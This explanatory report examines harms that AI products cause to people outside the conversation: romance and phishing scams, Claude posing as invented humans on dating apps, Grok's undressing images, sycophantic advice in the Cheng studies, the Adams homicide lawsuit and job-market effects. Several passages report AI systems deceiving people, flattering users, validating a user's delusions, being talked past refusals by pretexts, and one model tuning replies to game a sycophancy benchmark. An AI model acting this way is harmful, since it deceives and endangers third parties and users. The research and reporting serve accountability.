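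Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, found that scammers do use chatbots in this way. They interviewed 145 insiders from "romance-baiting" operations, most of them survivors of trafficking into guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In these scams, a stranger builds a romance or friendship with the target, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, routinely for polishing tone, translating and drafting replies. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made contact with targets and built trust before senior staff took over to extract the money. A chatbot that helps only with contact and trust-building may never receive a message that looks like fraud.

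The user may also be a victim. Reuters (2025) spoke to three former forced labourers who routinely used ChatGPT in the compounds, among them Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan held for about four months near the border between Myanmar and Thailand. Such a worker is acting for the gang, and a good rating from him might mean only that the tool had helped him meet his quota.

Some people sell AI tools to scammers. Anthropic (2025) described a Telegram bot that its operators marketed for romance scams. It offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the one with the most emotional intelligence. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, which would count as success for a small app. That figure doesn't show how many of them chose Claude or how many people they cheated.

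A larger case followed in April 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. It handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 for each person deceived. The studio also paid real people to make video calls, which made the apps more convincing.

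The people deceived were users of the apps but outsiders to Anthropic, whose customer was the studio. They had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out, so the longer the deception lasted, the more the studio's usage and revenue rose. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and that no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where the person had disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

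### How well AI-written scams work

Phishing messages trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away private information. Reuters worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, to test phishing emails written by chatbots. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails aimed at older people, picked the nine that seemed most convincing and sent them to 108 older volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link.

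That percentage counts people, most of whom could receive more than one email. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports 12 successes from 268 emails, or 4.5% per email. The security company Proofpoint told Reuters that 5.8% of the test scams its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 had worked. The chatbots' emails were therefore not unusually effective, although employees and retired volunteers may react differently.

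The test did not compare the AI's emails with human-written ones, and a click does not necessarily lead to a loss. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them careful, but the reporters chose the best nine emails, which would have raised the click rate. An earlier study by Heiding found that university students clicked on ChatGPT's phishing emails about as often as on human-written ones. On this evidence, AI makes phishing emails easier to write but not much more persuasive.

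Long conversations may be different. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, a human and an AI agent, and participants believed both were human. Both partners followed a trust-building plan that the researchers had modelled on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

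The comparison probably overstates the AI's effectiveness. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while a real scammer has months of practice. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and participants had agreed to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day, which real targets don't do.

One participant called the AI partner "nice and pleasant company" and "almost addictive". If the researchers had asked for a rating halfway through the week, the deceived participant would have given a good one. Measuring the recipient's experience therefore detects this kind of fraud only after the recipient has found out.

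Automatic filters did no better. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' moderation tools on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, which stopped before any theft. None of the tools correctly identified any of them. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8%, but for the wrong reasons, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment. By contrast, Meta's tool flagged 97.6% of a set of fake tax demands, which contained obvious threats.

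### What the official loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud for the first time in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses in 2025. PPC Land reports 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall, so AI-related fraud made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but bore 39% of the losses.

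A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI. That definition misses victims who never learned that a chatbot had written to them. It presumably includes people who invested in a fake fund advertised as using AI to trade, even if the scammers didn't use AI to deceive them.

The FBI thinks the first error is large. Investment scams with a reported AI link cost $632 million, out of more than $8 billion for all investment scams. The bureau takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI.

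Many victims also never report the crime. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America estimate that tries to correct for this and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both that figure and the federation's total for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's, so the correction seems to account for unreported crimes but not for crimes in which the use of AI went unnoticed.

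None of these figures measures how much fraud AI added. If a gang would have cheated 10 people without a chatbot and cheats 12 with one, the chatbot added two victims, though all 12 might mention AI in their complaints. The compounds were already huge businesses that ran on scripts and forced labour. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than using AI to hold the conversations. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would explain only a fifth of that rise.

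There are better reasons to expect the added harm to grow. AI translation lets workers write to targets in languages they don't speak, and some gangs have tested tools that let one person manage more conversations at once. If AI becomes cheaper than forced labour, cost will no longer discourage gangs from automating.

AI also prevents some fraud. The Canadian bank BMO told Reuters that it blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month, though it is unclear how much of that is due to AI. Official loss figures can't show how much fraud AI prevents because they leave out the frauds that filters stopped. Heiding and Lermen doubt that filters can solve the problem, since an honest message and a fraudulent one may be word for word the same, and they favour systems that verify the sender. A bank can have a good filter whether or not chatbots write scams, so the filter's benefits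 do not offset the harm from a chatbot version that helps scammers more.

### Refusals and bans

Most of the chatbots that Reuters tested refused when a request made the fraud obvious, but mild persuasion or a simple pretext often got them to comply. The same request could also fail in one session and succeed in another a few minutes later. Google retrained its Gemini chatbot after Reuters reported the results to the company.

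Refusing more often would annoy legitimate users. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask for help with affectionate messages is a scammer, and that a detector catches 90% of scammers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would catch 90 scammers and flag 1,998 innocent people. A developer who tested the detector on user satisfaction would see that it irritated many users but not that it protected potential victims. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that having the least restrictive policies is "an advantage for getting traffic".

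Developers can instead look at a whole account and close it. A ban removes a satisfied, paying customer, and it also lowers retention unless the company excludes banned accounts from the count. Anthropic banned the dating-app studio's accounts and passed information to Apple, Google and other AI companies. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI reports having disrupted more than 40 malicious networks. These companies do act on evidence other than user satisfaction.

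But bans tend to come late. The dating apps had reached 25,000 people in the two weeks that Anthropic examined. AI companies also sometimes rely on outsiders to discover abuse. Anthropic learned of the Telegram bot through an independent researcher's lead, and OpenAI learned of AkiraBot from a security company. Bans don't always last, either. In another case from 2026, an operator resold access to Claude to life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and returned within days of being banned. Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases for publication, so readers can't tell from its reports what share of scammers it catches.

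### Grok and the undressed photographs

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also works inside his social network X. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X users gained a feature on 29 December 2025 that let them alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes. Unlike fraudsters, who try to hide their purpose from the developer, these users made their requests in public, with a feature the company had just released. They received the pictures they had asked for, but the people in the photographs had no part in the exchange and no way to rate it.

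The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the Grok posts it reviewed, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days and scaled up the result (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to a CCDH table reproduced by The Decoder.

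The two estimates are closer than they look, because the newspaper counted only women, over nine days, while the CCDH also counted men and children. The CCDH put its figure for women alone at almost two million. It also estimated that about 23,000 images showed children. That corresponds to roughly 100 images in its sample, so chance alone could move the estimate by a fifth in either direction.

Neither total is a count of victims. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Indicator observed that a sizeable part of what was visible came from adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention. Even if nine in ten of the CCDH's estimated 3 million images were of that kind, 300,000 would not be.

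Grok's usage figures improved during the scandal. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites data from the research firm Apptopia showing that Grok's American market share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Over the previous 11 months, it had risen by an average of 1.1 points a month. Kantrowitz (2026) reports that downloads surged just as the news broke. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026) lists Grok among the App Store's ten most downloaded apps for the first time, with about seven million downloads in January.

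The images may not have caused the rise. Grok was already growing quickly, and worldwide news coverage brings in curious people who never use the image feature to undress anyone. But a manager who saw only the usage figures would have had no reason to withdraw the feature.

The pressure on X came from outside, and The New York Times reports that the images led governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States to open investigations. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers to undressing people on 14 January, though Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress them. The first restriction probably reduced the number of images, but it also gave people a reason to subscribe. Particle.news also lists a measure that blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. That measure followed the company's legal risk, since the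 harm to the person in a photograph is the same in every country.

The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. The ban, an amendment to the AI Act, also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It applies to the product, so regulators don't have to catch each user first. Most American rules on AI fraud that Reuters reviewed take the opposite approach. A new Texas law, for example, makes it a crime to run a financial scam with AI-generated media, but the company whose model produced the media is not liable. A scammer who may face prison under such a law is still a satisfied customer of the developer.

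## Advice that pleases one side of a conflict

Unlike a fraudster, someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister usually means no harm, but the advice can still hurt her. The chatbot gets only the user's account, and the sister isn't there to correct it. If the chatbot replies that leaving her off the guest list was perfectly reasonable, the user feels better, rates the answer highly and may never ring her to apologise.

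Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Anthropic found it in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, Anthropic says that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when users push back and tell only one side of the story.

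Training on user approval can make this worse. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a test for sycophancy in personal advice, found that the human preference data used to train models rewards such sycophancy. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable A/B results.

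If the sister tells the same chatbot her side of the quarrel, it may tell her that she is right too. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this moral sycophancy and treats it as the clearest sign of sycophancy, because a model that favours both sides must be judging inconsistently. Each sister is then both a satisfied user and an outsider to the other's conversation. The developer records two good ratings, which don't show that neither sister has apologised.

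### How often models side with the user

The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues released as a preprint in October 2025 and expanded for *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three sets of queries.

One set had 3,027 general requests for advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The human answers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. In the *Science* version, the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. Another set had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000, but the models cleared the poster in 51%. The last set had 6,560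 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47%. The headline figure in *Science*, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, seems to be the average of these three results, so it is best read as a gap in percentage points.

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and somebody else presumably had to take it down. The top human answer said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

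The rates for advice and harmful actions count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For the median model, 885 of the 3,027 advice replies (29%) and 22% of the replies about harmful actions did so. Most of the other replies answered the question without judging the user. When Cheng and colleagues counted these other replies in different ways, models still endorsed actions far more often than humans did.

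The models could give only a verdict on the Reddit posts, without explanation. A coin toss would have cleared half the posters, so the average of 51% may reflect poor judgement as much as flattery. The rate also varied widely between models. According to The Decoder, Gemini cleared 18% of the posters and Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, 79%. The choice of model could therefore matter a good deal to the other person in the dispute.

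### What a flattering answer does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments on how such answers affect people. In the vignette experiments, participants imagined that they were the poster in one of four Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved of their conduct or faulted it. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In another, added for the *Science* version, the researchers told participants either that the reply came from a person or that it came from an AI.

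In the live-chat experiment, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants then rated how right they had been and how good the replies were. They also rated whether they would use the chatbot again for similar questions, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change their behaviour. The table shows how much the approving replies changed these ratings, in points on a seven-point scale, according to the *Science* version.

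| | Vignette, tone varied | Vignette, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The preprint, which covered only the tone and live-chat experiments, reports the same results as percentages. Willingness to repair the conflict fell by 28% in the tone experiment and 10% in the live chat, while belief in being right rose by 62% and 25%. In both experiments, intention to return rose by 13% and trust in the chatbot rose by 6% to 9%. Rated quality rose by 9% in both, compared with 9% to 15% across the three experiments in *Science*.

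Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label reduced the effect on willingness to repair. When participants drafted messages to the other person in the vignettes, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. This may be because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The same randomised change therefore improved the user-side metrics and worsened the outlook for the other person. In the ten-candidate model's terms, the version with the higher measured U probably had the lower E. An ordinary A/B test would have given a developer good reason to release the flattering chatbot.

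This harm is easier to measure than the spillovers that A/B tests cancel out. The sister is affected mainly through one user, so if flattery makes that user less likely to apologise, the two groups will differ in how often they apologise. A developer could ask both groups a week later whether they had made up with the other person. Their answers would still be one side's account, but Cheng and colleagues needed only three survey questions to find an effect that ratings and retention would have missed.

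### Comparing flattery with neutral advice

These results describe what people said they would do after one sitting. Nobody contacted the other person or checked whether an apology followed. All the participants were in the United States, and a Reddit forum's verdict was the standard for who was at fault in the vignettes. Judgements from paid online workers led to similar results, but those workers may share some of the forum's norms.

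Nobody knew who was at fault in the live-chat conflicts. The critical chatbot condemned the participant's conduct regardless, so it would also have criticized someone who had good reason to avoid an abusive relative, even though an apology is not always the best outcome in such a case.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore compared flattery with condemnation, and condemnation may have widened the gap by making people more apologetic than balanced advice would have.

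*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that presented several perspectives and took no side. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less. The test did not measure willingness to apologise, so it does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it weakens the case that a single flattering answer does much more harm than a neutral one.

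Longer use did have an effect in a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Again, the researchers did not ask friends and relatives how they were affected.

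In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's style would therefore do little to help the people they are in conflict with.

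Both research teams used versions of GPT-4o in their experiments, and the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. Newer models can do better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, after the company trained it on invented conversations designed to push it toward the user's side. The improvement carried over to other kinds of advice.

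Whether a model appears to have improved depends on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* notes that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test that mainly measures agreement with factual claims, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT for counting appropriate warmth as sycophancy. In that study, GPT-5.6-Luna wrote replies intended to score as low as possible on ELEPHANT's measures of single replies. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most were too cold to pass a check for suitable emotional support. Training a chatbot to lower such a score might therefore make it unkind to the user without making it any fairer to the sister.

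### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In the worst cases, the user is seriously ill and the absent person is part of the user's delusion. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its partner Microsoft that December. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) describe the suit in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

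The estate alleges that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's paranoia for months and turned it against his mother. Soelberg had posted hours of video of himself scrolling through the conversations, in which ChatGPT tells him he isn't mentally ill and affirms his suspicions that people are conspiring against him. According to Collins and colleagues, it also agreed that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him. The lawsuit calls Adams "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" and says she had no idea what it was telling her son.

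OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but its statement did not address the merits of the allegations. It said it was improving how ChatGPT recognises distress, calms conversations and directs people to real-world support. The public conversations contain no specific discussion of killing Adams, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history. The lawsuit itself describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o, so the court will have to decide how much ChatGPT contributed.

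Usage data would probably have shown Soelberg as a devoted customer, because he kept returning and he and the chatbot professed love for each other. Those signals would have been misleading about both his welfare and his mother's. A developer that had checked on his wellbeing instead of his engagement might have protected both of them.

The case has moved slowly. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court grouped it with other lawsuits over ChatGPT and paused them all until a judge was assigned (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and Adams's estate opposed it. In July, Swift reported about two dozen such suits and wrote that the number could soon reach 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). New cases were still expected to join in October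 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal lawsuit over his suicide. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause it because it overlapped with the Adams case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to third parties, and so caused Adams's death, might be a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm and caused her son's. The ruling lets both cases continue but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable in either.

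OpenAI has given a fuller defence in another case about harm to a third party, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

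In a lawsuit filed on 9 April 2026, a woman says that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her. Here too, the parties dispute what the developer knew. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer says the company had refused to do so for months. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs.

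## Effects on workers and on people competing for the same places

A translator who loses a client to a chatbot usually has no legal claim, because the client was free to go elsewhere, whereas the woman who says ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions could ask a judge to block his account. Economists make a similar distinction and call the translator's loss a pecuniary externality, because it affects her only through the market. Standard welfare economics treats it as a transfer from her to the client that leaves society as a whole no poorer.

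### When a lost customer makes society poorer

Suppose a client pays a translator $100 for a document. If the client threatens to use AI and she cuts her price to $80, she loses $20 and the client gains $20, so the total stays the same.

Now suppose the client switches to an AI service for $20, which just covers the cost of the resources it uses. The client saves $80. The translator loses the $100 fee but uses the time for other work that pays $70, so she is $30 worse off. Together they gain $50, because a cheaper method produces the translation and she produces something else. Keeping her in the original job would cost the client more than it would save her.

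This argument depends on her finding the $70 job. If she can't find other work, and the free time is worth nothing to her, she loses the whole $100 while the client saves $80, so together they are $20 worse off. The client would rate the AI service equally highly in both cases.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that a displaced worker finds another job immediately, but a search can take months. If the worker does find one, somebody else may miss out on it, as the French job-placement trial suggested. The theory also assumes that people can insure against every risk. Insurers don't normally cover the risk that an occupation becomes obsolete, so someone who borrowed money to train for it bears that risk alone. Economists call this gap in insurance an incomplete market. A fall in wages can then reduce total welfare, because it hits people who had no way to protect themselves and may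 have to sell a home or give up a course. The losses can also last. Goldman Sachs research, summarised by Whiteboard Advisors, found that workers displaced by new technologies had lower earnings and less secure jobs over the following decade than workers who had never lost a job that way.

Even when the switch produces a net gain of $50, the translator is $30 poorer unless somebody compensates her. The client could pay her $40 of the $80 it gains and both would be better off, but clients almost never do this. Economists who call the switch efficient usually mean only that such a payment would be possible. If she is poor and the client is a large company, her $30 loss may also matter more than its $80 gain, because an extra dollar matters more to someone with less money.

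When data centres bid for a limited supply of power, household electricity bills may also rise for everyone on the same grid, including people who never use AI. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. In June 2025 Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year starting that month. That is roughly $140 per resident, although businesses pay part of it and many data centres do work other than AI.

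Much of that money goes to the owners of power plants, so it is largely a transfer. It becomes a loss to society if, for example, a utility builds new lines for a data centre and divides the bill among all its customers. The data centre's owner then doesn't pay the full cost of the project, and may build it even if it is worth less than that cost.

### Evidence from payrolls and official records

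Whether most displaced workers find work equivalent to the $70 job depends on the labour market, and researchers disagree about how much AI has changed that market so far.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment at one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. The paper ranks occupations by how much language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). On data to July 2025, the shortfall was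 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The young workers' losses came mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, since those already in exposed jobs did not leave more often. The losses also occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work.

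That last pattern is the best reason to suspect AI, but part of the gap may have another cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young workers' employment fell 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates left the gap unchanged, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved it to nine. With all three adjustments, the gap was eight points and no longer statistically significant.

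Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. These two possibilities can't be distinguished with the available data. The two groups of occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators, not causal estimates. Other economists give remote work a larger role. McKinsey cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that remote work accounts for much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment, because novices are harder to train at a distance.

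*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, tests the connection to AI more directly because it identifies which workplaces adopted chatbots. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 highly exposed occupations such as accountancy, customer support and software development. It then linked their answers to official records and compared adopters with non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. Young workers in exposed occupations lost ground in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't.

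This is good evidence that, up to the end of 2024, a Danish employer's own use of chatbots had not caused its young workers to lose their jobs. It is weaker evidence about AI's total effect. If people start asking a chatbot about their taxes, every accountancy firm may lose customers, whether or not it uses AI. The comparison would miss that shared loss, just as an A/B test would. The records also end before AI agents could do a day's work at a time.

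The American total is larger but harder to attribute to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

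The 1.5 million figure is the distance from a projected line, and anything that has changed since 2019 could have contributed to it. Possible causes besides AI include higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom, according to the report. If such changes had slowed white-collar growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019, they would account for the whole gap. A second comparison in the report is more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the economy it barely changed. But some of those industries, such as software, also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

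According to the report, the shortfall in workers comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. That makes any harm from AI difficult to trace to a product. Unlike someone who loses a job, a graduate whose applications fail has no particular employer to ask about it and cannot know which vacancies would have existed without AI.

### Call centres, and people who gain

Call centres are a useful test because chatbots can answer many of the same questions as their staff. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier.

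In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing. A general slump would probably have hurt both, so this comparison is more informative than the timing alone. It still can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes particular to call centres, such as self-service websites. Of the call-centre workers in these countries who moved to other jobs, only 10.8% went into technical support, software or similar roles where median pay rose. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

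The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, has not followed the worldwide trend. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centres and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, though it notes that hiring might have been even stronger without AI. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. If she is right, AI may be moving some calls from richer countries to Manila, benefiting workers who may never have chosen to use it.

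Customers can also gain. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance enabled support staff to resolve 15% more problems an hour, which should shorten the wait for callers who don't use AI themselves. Fortune reports an older finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Sellers reached foreign buyers without using a translation tool themselves. If the client in the first example is a publisher and passes on some of the $80, readers pay less for the book. The employment studies count jobs, hours and pay, so they don't measure how much of these savings reaches customers, though in competitive industries a good deal probably does.

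### When everyone can send more applications

Cheaper translation lets more people get translations, but making job applications faster to write doesn't create more jobs. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people compete for 100 jobs. Each has five hours and needs 30 minutes per application, so each sends ten. AI then cuts the time per application to 7.5 minutes, so each can send 40. Employers spend three minutes reading each application and choose fairly among the applicants.

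| Who uses AI | Applications per job | Chance of a job with AI | Chance of a job without AI | Reading time per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | – | 10% | 5 hours |
| One applicant | 100 | about 33% | 10% | 5 hours |
| Half of them | 250 | about 16% | about 4% | 12.5 hours |
| Everyone | 400 | 10% | – | 20 hours |

The first person to use AI more than triples their chance, while each rival's chance falls too little to notice. Once everyone uses it, each applicant still spends five hours for a 10% chance, but each employer has four times as much to read. Nobody can safely go back, because if one applicant returned to writing ten letters by hand, their chance would fall to 2.5%. The students who stayed on TikTok because their classmates were there had a similar problem.

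An A/B test that gave the tool to half the applicants would produce the results in the third row. Applicants with the tool would be four times as likely to get a job as those without it, but releasing it to everyone would not raise anyone's chance. Half of the 12-point difference comes from the users' gain and half from the control group's loss.

The example leaves out some benefits. Applicants might send only 15 letters and keep the rest of the time they save, and people who apply more widely may find jobs that suit them better. Employers can also use AI to read the letters, though applicants then have a reason to tailor their letters to the AI.

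Job applications seem to be increasing. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites LinkedIn's 2025 report of a 45% rise in a year, an increase many people attribute mainly to AI. Agents that search and apply on their own could add many more. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) predicts that AI agents will make searching and contracting easier but also congest markets, and warns that agents can leave a market worse off even when each person has good reason to use one.

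### Letters that no longer separate applicants

Longer queues would matter less if employers could still pick out the best applicants quickly. A careful application letter used to take time to write, and good applicants found that effort easier or more worthwhile. This made the letter what economists call a costly signal of ability.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short coding jobs. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin told the Tuck School of Business. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job. Before such models became common, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted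 who would complete the job. After the models became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without the written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to need higher pay to take a job, so they lose out when employers have little to compare but price. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were very slightly better off because lower wages made up for weaker hires, so a platform that monitored only its paying customers would have noticed almost nothing wrong. Galdin and Silbert deliberately left out AI's other effects, such as making weaker workers better at the job.

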